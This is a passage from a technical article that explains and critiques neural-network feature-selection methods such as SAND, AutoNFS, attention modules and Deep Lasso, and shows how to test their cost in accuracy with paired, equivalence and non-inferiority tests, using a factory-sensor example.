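where *g*ᵢ is random noise and τ is called the temperature. The temperature starts at 2 and falls by 0.3% after each pass through the data. If a score and its noise add up to 1, the gate is at 0.62 in the beginning. After 1,000 passes the temperature is about 0.1, and the same sum gives a gate of almost exactly 1. Training can therefore explore combinations of half-open gates before it has to commit itself. At the end, the method keeps the inputs with positive scores.

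AutoNFS is called automatic because the user does not specify the number of inputs. The penalty is λ times the average gate value, and Wydmański and Śmieja report that λ = 1 worked well across their data sets. But λ still determines how useful an input must be to stay in the network. With λ = 1 and *n* inputs, closing one gate lowers the penalty by 1/*n*, so an input stays roughly if removing it would raise the loss by more than that. The threshold is 0.2 for the motor's five sensors. Adding 95 useless columns to the data would lower it to 0.01, and humidity might stay in the network only because of those columns. In regression, how strict the threshold is also depends on the units of the outcome.

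### Setting the number of inputs in advance

A factory may have a budget for exactly three sensors. SAND, the noise-adding layer of Pad and colleagues, takes that number as a setting. It replaces each reading *x*ᵢ by

*x̃*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ, with *a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ² = *k*.

The multipliers *a*ᵢ are called gains, *k* is the number of inputs to keep, and *z*ᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The layer rescales the gains at every step to meet the condition, so the loss function doesn't change. If the motor's five sensors start with equal gains and *k* = 3, each gain is √(3/5), or 0.77.

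A larger gain for vibration gives the network a cleaner vibration reading. The other gains must then shrink, which makes those readings noisier and less useful, so training has even less reason to favour them. Pad and colleagues describe this as a reinforcing loop that pushes *k* gains to 1 and the rest to 0. They support it with a calculation for linear regression, which goes as follows when there is one outcome:

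1. The regression gives each noisy reading a weight *w*ᵢ. Because the noise is independent of the data, it simply adds its own variance to the expected squared error. The extra term is σ² times the sum of *w*ᵢ²(1 − *a*ᵢ)².
2. Let *u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ be the total effect of the original reading. The extra term is then σ² times the sum of *u*ᵢ²(1/*a*ᵢ − 1)². For the same total effect, a gain of 1 costs nothing, a gain of 0.5 costs σ²*u*ᵢ², and a gain of 0.2 costs 16 times as much.
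3. Find the gains that minimise this cost while their squares still add up to *k*. The standard method for such problems introduces a number *c*, called a Lagrange multiplier. At the solution, the extra term equals *c*·(*k* − *a*₁³ − … − *a*ₙ³).
4. The best gains lie between 0 and 1, where a cube is never larger than a square. The cubes can therefore add up to *k* only if every gain is exactly 0 or 1, and in that case the extra term is zero.

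This calculation is convincing when *k* inputs carry all the information. It is weaker when more than *k* inputs are useful, because *c* depends on the weights and gains, so removing the extra term may increase the rest of the error. Suppose the outcome is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, where the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the engineer sets *k* = 2. Selecting two inputs leaves an expected squared error of 1. Giving all three a gain of 0.82 also satisfies the condition, and with σ = 1.5, the value Pad and colleagues used throughout their benchmark, the best regression weights then reduce the error to 0.31. Selecting two inputs therefore does not minimize the error here. It is better than the even split when there is enough noise, since at σ = 4 the even split has an error of 1.34.

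After training, Pad and colleagues keep the *k* largest gains, set the others to zero and use the network without retraining. This does little harm if the gains have separated into values near 0 and values near 1, as they did when the team selected 30 of the 77 proteins in a mouse dataset. An engineer should check the gains first, because if several lie well between 0 and 1, the network is relying on inputs it would lose and needs either a larger *k* or retraining.

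Bugata and Drotár (2020), in *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints*, use a layer that selects at most as many inputs as it has neurons. Each neuron receives all the inputs, and two conditions push it to copy just one of them. The absolute values of its weights may add up to at most 1, and its output must have a variance of at least 1. If each input has a variance of 1, two independent inputs with weights of 0.5 give a variance of only 0.5, while a single input with a weight of 1 gives exactly 1. Two neurons can copy the same input, so the layer may select fewer inputs than it has neurons. This method also fails when inputs are identical, because the average of two identical thermometer readings has the same variance as either one. The conditions are added to the loss as penalties, so training satisfies them only approximately.

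### Attention modules

In an attention module, a small network calculates the multipliers from the readings instead of storing one fixed number per input. Attention-based feature selection (AFS) calculates two scores for each input, one for keeping it and one for dropping it. The softmax function turns them into a multiplier between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give *e*²/(*e*² + *e*⁰) ≈ 0.88. The main network receives the multiplied readings, and both networks train together.

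Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the module ranks the inputs without removing any. The multipliers can also change with the readings, so the engineer has to average them to get a global ranking. The hidden layers can compensate for a small multiplier, so the ranking has the same weakness as one from a jointly trained layer.

Sequential Attention, one of the methods that Pad and colleagues compared with SAND, learns a single set of softmax weights for all records. It works in several rounds, and in each round it estimates how much another input would add to those already chosen. This should help with nearly identical inputs, since a second thermometer adds little once the first has been chosen.

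Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, already contain attention, so they need no extra module. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer designed for tables of data. The transformer represents each input as a list of numbers and gathers information from all of them in one additional summary position. Each input's score is the attention it receives from the summary position, averaged over all layers and validation records. Computing these scores takes little extra work once the transformer is trained. However, attention only determines the proportions in which the network mixes the inputs' representations, so an input with little attention can still have a large effect if its representation contains large numbers. Wydmański and Śmieja note that researchers dispute whether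 attention explains a model's predictions at all.

### Penalising the network's sensitivity

Cherepanova and colleagues also propose Deep Lasso, which penalises an input's effect on the loss instead of any particular weights. Training minimises

α·loss + (1 − α)·(‖*d*₁‖ + … + ‖*d*ₙ‖).

The list *d*ᵢ contains one number for each training record: how fast the loss would change if input *i* changed slightly in that record. As in group lasso, ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of the list. After training, these lengths serve as the importance scores.

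These slopes account for all the layers, so it doesn't matter how the network divides an input's effect among them. In the earlier example, where vibration had the larger layer weight but temperature had the larger effect, the slopes correctly rank temperature first. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the slopes unchanged, so they avoid the loophole in group lasso.

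For linear regression, Cherepanova and colleagues prove that Deep Lasso is equivalent to the ordinary lasso if the penalty uses the slopes of the model's output, because the output's slope with respect to an input is that input's weight. Deep Lasso normally uses the slopes of the loss instead. With squared error, the slope of the loss is the slope of the output multiplied by twice the prediction error, so a record that the network predicts perfectly contributes nothing to the scores, and records with large errors count most. For an overfitted network, it is better to calculate the scores on validation data.

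Deep Lasso works with any network that has usable gradients with respect to its inputs, including transformers, where a penalty on first-layer weights may have no obvious equivalent. In the benchmark, it did best when many of the candidate inputs were products of other inputs. Each training step takes more computation because it has to calculate how the gradients change with the weights. Deep Lasso also produces only a ranking, so Cherepanova and colleagues kept the top inputs and trained new networks on them.

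### How the methods compare

The table lists the settings an engineer would normally have to choose. The researchers kept the values in brackets fixed or recommend them as defaults.

| Method | Number of inputs set directly? | Loss changed? | Retraining needed? | Settings | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | No | Yes | Advisable, since the penalty shrinks the kept weights | λ | None known for selection in deep networks |
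| Adaptive group lasso | No | Yes | A second round is part of the method | λ, ζ, γ (2) | Finds the relevant inputs given enough data, under the conditions above |
| LassoNet | No, but one series covers many numbers | Yes, and adds a skip connection | Recommended for best predictions | *M* (10); λ rises automatically | None for selection |
| Stochastic gates | No | Yes | No | λ, σ (0.5) | Ideal search has the right solution; none for training |
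| AutoNFS | No | Yes | Optional | λ (1), temperature schedule | None |
| SAND | Yes | No | No, if the gains have separated | *k*, σ (1.5), exponent in the condition on the gains (2) | Partial argument for linear regression |
| Attention module (AFS) | No, ranking only | No, but adds a network | Yes, on the kept inputs | Size of the attention network | None |
| Deep Lasso | No, ranking only | Yes | Yes, on the kept inputs | α | Equivalent to the lasso in linear regression |

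## Testing whether the layer costs accuracy

A jointly trained layer doesn't have to lower accuracy, because the hidden weights can compensate for the layer's weights. A post-hoc layer has no effect on accuracy if the engineer removes it after the analysis. If a layer stays in the network, its effect is uncertain, because the penalty, the extra weights and the small starting values change how the network trains. The network may then predict better or worse than it would without the layer, so the engineer has to measure the difference.

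### A fair comparison

Suppose the factory wants to know whether a jointly trained layer would make its motor network less accurate. A fair test could go like this:

1. Decide on the margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy that the factory would accept in return for a ranking.
2. Divide the records into training, validation and test data in several different ways. All records from the same motor go into the same part.
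3. Tune the baseline network and the network with the layer using the same number of attempts, and judge each attempt on validation data.
4. Train both networks on every division of the records, with new random starting weights each time.
5. Score both networks once on each division's test data, and analyse the differences between the paired scores.

Step 3 matters because the layer adds two settings, its activation function and λ. An engineer who tries three functions and four values of λ gives the network with the layer twelve attempts. If the layer makes no difference, and scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of twelve attempts will be about 0.8 points above the average by luck. Choosing the settings on validation data keeps this luck out of the final score. But some settings really are better, and twelve attempts give the network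 more chances to find them, so the baseline needs twelve attempts too, for instance with different learning rates.

The following invented scores show why step 5 uses pairs.

| Division | Baseline accuracy (%) | With the layer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 91.2 | 91.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 92.6 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 93.7 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 90.9 | 90.5 | −0.4 |

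On average the layer costs 0.4 points. The scores vary by several points from one division to the next, because some test sets contain harder cases. But both networks face the same cases, so the difference between them varies much less. Its standard deviation is 0.33, which gives a standard error of 0.33/√6 = 0.13 and a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.1. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared the two columns as separate groups would get an interval from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. (Both intervals are somewhat too narrow if the divisions share training records, as they usually do, because the runs are then not independent.)

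### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The unpaired analysis finds no significant difference between the networks, but this doesn't show that the layer preserves accuracy, because a loss of two points would also fit the analysis. In an ordinary significance test, we assume that there is no difference and check whether the data contradict that assumption. Noisy scores from a few runs rarely contradict it, so a poor experiment makes it easier to report that interpretability did not reduce accuracy.

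Very large experiments have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, includes more than 11,000 paired trials. At that size, even an effect far too small to matter is statistically significant.

An equivalence test avoids both problems by reversing the starting assumption. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin and requires the data to refute that. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. If *d* is the average difference, SE its standard error and δ the margin, the two test statistics are

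*T*₋ = (*d* + δ)/SE and *T*₊ = (*d* − δ)/SE.

With a margin of one point, the paired scores in the table give *T*₋ = (−0.4 + 1)/0.134 = 4.5 and *T*₊ = (−0.4 − 1)/0.134 = −10.4. For six pairs and a 5% error rate, *T*₋ must be above 2.02 and *T*₊ below −2.02, so the networks are equivalent within one point. Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −1 and +1 gives the same answer. An ordinary paired test on these scores would also find a significant loss, so the layer does lower accuracy, but by an amount the factory had agreed to accept.

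A factory would accept a layer that improved its predictions, so it needs only the first of the two tests. This non-inferiority test checks whether the loss in accuracy is smaller than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends it for claims such as "same accuracy with less energy". The guide uses the slightly stricter 95% interval.

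The margin is the hardest part to justify. The guide advises tying it to a practical limit, such as an energy budget, and fixing it before seeing the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two percentage points for accuracy, because its paired comparisons cannot detect a smaller difference, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. For a network that is right 97.6% of the time, a two-point margin would allow the error rate to nearly double, from 2.4% to 4.4%. *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) sets the margin at a fifth of the baseline's smallest error, by analogy with the 20% rule for generic medicines. For the same network, this would allow only about half a point.

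Authors who cannot agree on a margin can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and report the smallest margin their data would support. In the motor example, that margin is 0.7 points, and readers can judge whether it is small enough.

As a rule of thumb, if the true difference is zero and the paired differences have a standard deviation *s*, the non-inferiority test needs about 6.2·(*s*/δ)² pairs of runs for an 80% chance of success, so halving the margin δ quadruples the number of pairs. With *s* = 0.33 and a margin of a quarter of a point, the formula gives 11 pairs, and a small experiment needs one or two more because *s* is uncertain.

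### Four comparisons from 2021

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues report relative performance, which compares the network with the layer to the same network without it. For classification it is

(F1 with the layer) / (F1 without the layer),

where F1 is a score that combines precision, the share of a network's fault reports that are right, with recall, the share of actual faults that it finds. A perfect F1 is 1. For regression the fraction is the other way up,

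(error without the layer) / (error with the layer),

so that values above 1 always favour the layer. The error here is the mean squared error.

The two versions use different scales. If the layer cuts a squared error from 100 to 80, the relative performance is 1.25, although the error fell by 20%. In classification, if the baseline has an F1 of 0.99, the relative performance can't exceed about 1.01, even if the layer eliminates every mistake.

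The table below gives the best value for each data set and the value for AFS, the attention module described earlier. AFS reached its best value with all inputs on every data set.

| Data set | With the layer | Inputs kept | Meaning | With AFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing faults | 1.0014 | 44 of 100 | F1 0.14% higher | 0.9997 |
| Jet engines, one operating condition | 1.0104 | 12 of 14 | Error 1.0% lower | 1.0515 |
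| Jet engines, six operating conditions | 0.9995 | 14 of 14 | Error 0.05% higher | 0.9761 |
| Gas plant | 1.1979 | 10 of 10 | Error 16.5% lower | 1.1664 |

On the bearing data, the two networks' scores differ by about one of the 883 test records, since one more correct answer raises a score near 1 by about 0.11%. If the networks disagreed on only five records, with one right on three and the other right on two, the gap of one record would have a standard error of about 2.2 records. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues call the difference too small to be conclusive.

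The first two gains also come from choosing the number of inputs on the test data. For each data set, the researchers tested the network with only its top-ranked input, then with its top two, and so on, and reported the best result. For the bearings, that is the best of 100 test scores, compared with a single score for the baseline. Their gas-plant results show how much such a choice can lower test error. To evaluate mutual information, a filter that measures how much each input reveals about the outcome, they masked the lowest-ranked inputs in the baseline network without retraining or changing it. With one of the ten inputs masked, its test error was 0.7% lower than with all ten. The reported gain of 1.0% for the first jet-engine data set is not much larger.

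None of the four results includes the spread over repeated runs, but AFS gives a rough idea of how large it might be. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues trained two versions of the module that differed only in the size of one layer. On the first jet-engine data set, one scored 1.0515 and the other 1.0392. If such a small change can shift the result by 1.2%, whether by chance or not, a single gain of 1.0% is weak evidence of the feature-selection layer's effect. The test set is also effectively smaller than its 13,096 records suggest, because they come from only 100 engines and records from the same engine resemble each other. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for data grouped in this way. It counts right and wrong answers within each group, here an engine, and accounts for both models having been scored on the same groups.

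The gas-plant gain, which Figueroa Barraza and colleagues report as a 19.79% increase in performance, is too large to dismiss in this way. But the network achieved it with all ten inputs, so removing unhelpful inputs cannot explain it. The gain is also not specific to this layer, because the two versions of AFS, which work quite differently, scored 1.1664 and 1.1503.

The improvement may come from a baseline network that happened to train badly. All three ratios use the same baseline error as the numerator, so one bad run would make every alternative look good. Training the baseline ten times would show whether this happened. The improvement may also come from the layer's initial weights. They start at 1/*n*, here 0.1, so the hidden layers at first receive inputs a tenth of their usual size, which can change the solution that training reaches. An engineer could test this by dividing the baseline's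 inputs by ten, or by adding a layer with its weights fixed at 0.1. If the error falls just as much, the factory can get the improvement without the layer.

Tuning is a third possible explanation. The layer's activation function and λ differed widely between the data sets, which suggests a separate search for each. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues recommend tuning these settings together with the rest of the network. They then gave the baseline the same configuration without the layer, so its learning rate and training length may have been ones that suited the network with the layer. They mention validation data only for the bearings.

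The random division of the gas-plant data also makes the comparison less certain. The plant recorded its measurements every 20 minutes, and the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the 5,915 records to training. About 96% of the test records therefore have a training record from 20 minutes before or after. A network can do well by memorizing similar records, so the comparison may come out differently for a new month. The water-quality model of Neji and colleagues, for example, did far worse on later data than on a random division.

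Figueroa Barraza and colleagues conclude that the layer "at least maintains the same level of performance". Their results show no sign of a large loss of accuracy, and any loss is unlikely for the gas plant. On the other data sets, single runs would not reveal a loss of about one percent.

### Five data sets from 2026

Suwa and colleagues compared three networks on each data set: a baseline, a network with a jointly trained layer, and the baseline with a post-hoc layer. They repeated the training 11 or 15 times, each time leaving out a different part of the training data, and averaged the scores. Two of the data sets are artificial. One is the XOR problem with 48 irrelevant inputs, and the other, SynthA, has 30 informative and 70 irrelevant inputs. The spam inputs are word counts from emails, and the liver and breast inputs are gene activities in tissue samples. The numbers of test records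 below follow from the published percentages.

| Data set | Inputs | Records | Test records | Runs | Baseline F1 | Jointly trained layer | Post-hoc layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 50 | 500 | 100 | 11 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SynthA | 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 11 | Lower than both (no figure) | 0.954 | 0.916 |
| Spam | 3,000 | 5,172 | About 1,034 | 11 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| Liver | 22,284 | 48 | 5 | 15 | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.827 |
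| Breast | 54,676 | 151 | 15 or 16 | 15 | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.970 |

For XOR, the baseline's shortfall of 0.001 corresponds to about one mistake in 1,100 answers. SynthA offers better evidence that a layer can help. The jointly trained network was right on about 11 more of the 300 test records than the network with the post-hoc layer. Both beat the baseline, but without its score we can't tell by how much. The layer may help by giving the network an easy way to reduce the influence of the 70 useless inputs.

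The liver scores are weaker evidence for both layers than they appear, because each test would have used only five of the 48 samples (10 percent, rounded up). One misclassified sample changes the score of a run by 0.2 and the average over 15 runs by 0.013. The three averages correspond to 60, 63 and 62 correct answers out of 75.

The published standard deviations make it possible to go further and work out the individual runs:

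| Correct answers in a run | Baseline | Jointly trained layer | Post-hoc layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 run | 0 runs | 0 runs |
| 4 of 5 | 13 runs | 12 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 of 5 | 1 run | 3 runs | 2 runs |

These counts are the only ones that fit the published averages and spreads for tests of five samples. They also reproduce the published precision scores if the test set had three samples of one class and two of the other, and the usual mistake was misclassifying one of the three. Nearly every run therefore classified exactly four samples correctly. If each run had used five new samples, with a 20% chance of error on each, the standard deviation of the baseline's scores would have been about 0.18 instead of the published 0.076. Most likely, all 45 runs used the same five samples, and nearly every network misclassified the same one.

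In that case the standard deviation measures only the random variation between training runs, and leaves out the much greater uncertainty about how accurate the networks would be on other patients. Four correct answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy between 28% and 99%, and more training runs would not narrow that range. The advantage of the jointly trained layer is three more correct answers, on samples that the baseline had also been given 15 times.

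The breast data have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Each run has only 15 or 16 test samples, so a single mistake changes its score by about 0.06. The gap of 0.028 between the baseline and the post-hoc layer is less than half a misclassified sample per run.

### Which of the differences are significant

Suwa and colleagues first used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They then compared individual pairs with Dunn's test, requiring a p-value below 0.01 throughout. They describe the post-hoc layer as comparable to the baseline and better than the jointly trained layer for spam, and as comparable to both for liver and breast.

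A rough calculation from the published figures agrees. For spam, t-tests give a p-value below 0.001 for the baseline against the jointly trained layer, about 0.004 for the post-hoc layer against the jointly trained one, and about 0.1 for the baseline against the post-hoc layer. For liver, a Kruskal-Wallis test on the reconstructed counts gives a p-value of 0.36. For breast, the largest gap is between the baseline and the post-hoc layer, and its p-value of about 0.013 is just above the threshold.

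On real data, the only clear difference from a baseline was a loss of accuracy on the spam data set, which has by far the most test records. The jointly trained layer lowered the score by 0.8 points. Of the 1,034 test emails, the baseline misclassified about 25 and the network with the layer about 33, a third more.

The same figures give a 90% interval for the accuracy loss of 0.5 to 1.1 points with the jointly trained layer and 0 to 0.6 points with the post-hoc layer. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point, the post-hoc layer would pass and the jointly trained layer would narrowly fail. Both would pass with a margin of two points. Both would fail with a margin of 0.5 points, a fifth of the baseline's error, because even the post-hoc layer's loss could be as high as 0.6 points. Nobody fixed a margin beforehand, so these results only illustrate how much the outcome depends on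 the margin chosen.

The Kruskal-Wallis test is not ideal here because it treats the three sets of runs as independent. If the networks used the same divisions of the data, a paired test such as Friedman's would have been more likely to detect small losses. The comparison with the jointly trained layer is also hard to interpret, because Suwa and colleagues write that all their models had different architectures. This may mean only that each data set had its own architecture. But if the baseline and the network with the layer also had different hidden layers, that difference could explain part of the accuracy loss on the spam data.

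The post-hoc comparison doesn't have this problem, because both networks use the same frozen hidden layers. But adding the post-hoc layer involves additional training, so a claim that the layer improves predictions requires comparison with a baseline that has also been trained further, for instance with a few more passes through the data at a low learning rate.

Suwa and colleagues conclude that the post-hoc layer maintains the original network's predictive power and typically improves it. Predictive power is necessarily maintained if the engineer removes the layer, and the spam results support the claim well if a loss of up to 0.6 points is acceptable. The evidence for improvement comes mainly from SynthA, because the gains on XOR and the tissue samples amount to only a few more correct answers.

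### Other comparisons with and without a layer

In a more careful experiment, *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) simulated the electrical activity of a patch of the brain and trained networks to infer four properties of the simulated tissue, such as the strength of its connections. The inputs were seven statistics of the signal at each of five electrodes. A small network in front of the main one multiplied each statistic by a weight between 0 and 1. These weights change from case to case, so the small network is closer to an attention module than to a layer with fixed weights.

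The researchers tried two versions. In the first, a sigmoid function set each weight independently. In the second, a softmax function made the seven weights add up to 1, so one could grow only if others shrank. They trained each version and a baseline nine times with newly simulated data, and in each round scored all three on the same 250 new cases. The score was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

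| Property of the tissue | Baseline R² | Sigmoid weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| Input from other regions | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.653 |
| Time scale | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Inhibition | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.885 |
| Average, as published | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.761 |

The sigmoid version shows no sign of a loss of accuracy. The softmax version did worse on all four properties, and the variation it left unexplained rose by 14%, from 0.209 to 0.239. Deshmukh and colleagues call the loss negligible for both versions because the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. This is again an unpaired comparison, although their design allowed a paired one, which they use elsewhere in the study. To measure the importance of each statistic, they retrained the baseline without it and compared the scores run by run. Leaving out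 the statistic Hjorth mobility lowered R² by 0.031, with a standard deviation of only 0.009 across the nine runs, and they report that drop as significant. The softmax version lowered R² by 0.030, so if its paired differences varied about as much, that drop was significant too.

The test they used for importance is simple enough to use for any such comparison. If a change to the network makes no difference, each run's paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Nine runs allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs, and in only two of them do all nine differences have the same sign, so that result has a p-value of 2/512, or about 0.004. Each training run took about three minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. Nine runs each of the baseline and the two versions would take less than an hour and a half, so there is little reason to rely on single runs when networks are this small.

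Competition between the weights may explain why softmax reduced accuracy more than sigmoid. When several statistics are needed at once, softmax cannot pass them all at full strength, and the main network cannot scale them back up because the weights differ from case to case. Sigmoid weights can all stay high. Although neither version reduced accuracy much, neither was a good guide to importance, since both gave a low rank to the statistic whose removal reduced accuracy most.

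Many studies of selection layers do not isolate the layer's effect on accuracy. Pad and colleagues compare an ordinary network that uses all inputs with a network that uses a fixed number of inputs selected by SAND, their noise-adding layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 0.978 with all 784 pixels to 0.962 with 60. On Madelon, an artificial data set in which most of the 500 inputs are noise, accuracy rose from 0.575 with all inputs to 0.732 with five. Both changes combine the effect of adding the layer with the effect of removing inputs.

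To separate the two, one can train an ordinary network on the inputs that the layer selected. Pad and colleagues came close to this with a data set of six informative inputs and 100 columns of added noise, from which each method had to choose six. Over ten runs, group lasso made 59 of its 60 choices correctly and SAND made 58. The researchers retrained the group-lasso network from scratch on the selected inputs, and it reached an accuracy of 0.910. They did not retrain the SAND network, which reached 0.897. The choices were almost the same, so most of the gap probably comes from keeping SAND's weights, which were learned in the presence of noise. Pad and colleagues also point to the missing retraining, and to chance.

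Comparing selection methods does not show how much accuracy a network loses by using the layer either. *Embedded feature selection for neural networks via learnable drop layer* (2024) reports remarkable improvements over three other selection approaches across 17 data sets. A network with the layer could beat all three and still be less accurate than the same network without feature selection.

*FeaSel-Net* (Fischer, Birk and colleagues, 2022) builds a limit on accuracy loss into training. Once the network performs well, the method removes inputs in stages, letting the network adapt after each stage. It stops when it reaches the desired number of inputs, or when accuracy falls below a set threshold and does not recover. As with a margin, the engineer must decide in advance how much accuracy is enough. However, the threshold applies to a single network in a single run, so a lucky run can meet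 it with fewer inputs than the next run would need.

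## Deciding how many inputs to keep, and what dropping the rest costs

A factory can use a selection layer only to choose its sensors, and then train an ordinary network on the chosen ones. This network loses accuracy only because it has fewer inputs, and an engineer can measure the loss by comparing it with an ordinary network that uses all of them. Suppose the layer lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and dropping two of the motor's five sensors lowers it by 0.3. The factory loses only the 0.3 points, because the final network doesn't include the layer.

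### From a ranking to a cut

The usual procedure adds inputs in ranked order:

1. Rank the inputs using only the training records.
2. Measure performance on validation records with the top input alone, then with the top two, and so on up to the full set.
3. Plot performance against the number of inputs.
4. Choose the smallest number whose performance lies within the accepted margin of the full set's.
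5. Score the chosen network once on the test records.

Ranking the inputs on the training records alone matters most when there are many more inputs than records. The breast data of Suwa and colleagues has 54,676 gene activities but only 151 samples, so many genes will match the diagnosis by chance. If the engineer ranks the genes on all 151 samples, the top of the list will include genes that match by chance in the test samples too, and the test score will be too high.

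With hundreds of inputs, a few points on the curve are enough. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of selection methods, uses five. For a data set with *p* inputs, where *p* is at most 100, it keeps one sixth of them, two sixths and so on up to five sixths. If *p* is larger, it keeps *p*^(1/6), *p*^(2/6) and so on up to *p*^(5/6). It rounds every size up. For 100 inputs, the sizes are 17, 34, 50, 67 and 84. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, they are 4, 10, 28, 86 and 259, so most of the points are at small sizes.

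Inputs beyond a flat stretch in the curve may still be useful. In the XOR example, adding the valve signal doesn't help until the pump signal is added too. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues found a similar pattern in the jet engines with one operating condition. Mutual information, which scores each input separately, ranked two measurements of core speed last of the 14 inputs. Performance stayed low through the top 12 inputs and then rose suddenly. The engineer should therefore plot the whole curve before deciding how many inputs to keep.

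### Masking or retraining

An engineer can measure how well a shorter list of inputs performs by masking or retraining. Masking involves training one network on all the inputs and then setting the dropped ones to zero, which is their average if the data are standardised. This shows how much the existing network relies on the dropped inputs. To measure how well a network of the same kind can do without them, the engineer trains a new network on each shorter list.

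Masking an input and retraining without it can give very different estimates of the accuracy lost. Suppose a network estimates a bearing's temperature by averaging two thermometers that always agree. Masking one halves the estimate, so the network makes large errors. A retrained network gives the remaining thermometer twice the weight and loses no accuracy. Both results are correct, because the original network uses both thermometers even though the factory needs only one.

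Apart from chance and imperfect training, retraining should never give lower accuracy than masking. Setting an input to zero only removes its term from the sums in the first hidden layer, so a new network without that input could use the same remaining weights and produce the same outputs. A masking curve therefore tends to overstate how much accuracy a factory would lose by dropping inputs if it retrained its network afterwards. Masking is the right test for an auditor who wants to know which inputs a network in service depends on. It also shows what would happen if a sensor failed and the software replaced its readings with the average.

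Masking is popular because it takes much less training. A full curve for the 100 bearing inputs takes one training run with masking and 100 with retraining, or 500 if the engineer repeats each retraining run five times. In *Evaluating the Impact of Removing Low-relevance Features in Non-retrained Neural Networks*, Corona-Bermúdez, Menchaca-Méndez and colleagues tested how much accuracy masking loses. They removed low-ranked inputs from plain networks and from transformers for tabular data, without retraining either, and compared the results with retrained versions of XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The networks stayed competitive, especially when no more than 20% of the inputs were missing, and were much faster to evaluate. But XGBoost is a different type of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of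 retraining. A network that starts out more accurate than XGBoost can lose accuracy to masking and still look competitive.

A reasonable compromise is to use masking to plot the whole curve of accuracy against the number of inputs kept, then retrain with three or four input counts around the likely cutoff. Masking tends to overstate the accuracy lost, so at least one of those counts should be clearly smaller than the cutoff estimated from masking.

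### Scoring the whole curve

To compare rankings, Figueroa Barraza and colleagues reduce each curve to one number, the ranking quality score:

RQS = 2·(1·PM₁ + 2·PM₂ + … + *N*·PM_N) / (maxPM·*N*·(*N* + 1)).

PMₙ is the performance with the top *n* of *N* inputs, and maxPM is the highest value on the curve. A ranking that reaches its maximum with the first input and stays there scores 1. Here are two possible curves for four inputs:

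| Ranking | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.8 + 2.7 + 4 = 9.4 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 1.8 + 3 + 4 = 9.3 | 0.93 |

The researchers intend the score to reward rankings that level off with few inputs. In this example, ranking A scores higher although it needs all four inputs to reach its maximum, while B needs only three. A leads by 0.4 with one input and B by 0.1 with three, and the triple weight at three inputs does not quite make up the difference. A factory that would never run its motors with a single sensor should prefer B.

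For longer lists, the weights favour the end of the curve where most inputs are kept. With 100 inputs, the part above 50 inputs carries 75% of the weight, so the score mostly reflects how well a network copes with losing its lowest-ranked inputs. The score also depends on the number of inputs. With 14 inputs, a ranking that achieved nothing until the last input was added would still score 2/15, or 0.133. On the jet engines with six operating conditions, the six methods scored between 0.152 and 0.175. The selection layer scored highest, but most of its score came from the last point on the curve, where all the inputs are kept and their ranking has no effect.

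Because the score is divided by maxPM, it doesn't show how good the performance was. On the gas-plant data, the attention module AFS scored 0.49 with a best error 14% below the baseline's, while mutual information scored 0.76 with an error less than 1% below the baseline's. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the performance. An engineer deciding how many inputs to keep can learn more from the curve than from the score.

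### The 95% rule

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues choose how many inputs to keep in two ways. The first is to keep the number that gives the highest performance. The second is to keep the smallest number that reaches 95% of that maximum, for cases where sensors are expensive and a small loss of performance is acceptable. The table gives the results of the second rule. ReliefF, the best competing method on two data sets, is a filter that compares each record with its nearest neighbours and gives higher scores to inputs whose values differ when the outcomes differ.

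| Data set | Inputs | Selection layer | Best other ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing faults | 100 | 29 | 63 (ReliefF) |
| Jet engines, one operating condition | 14 | 9 | 10 (ReliefF) |
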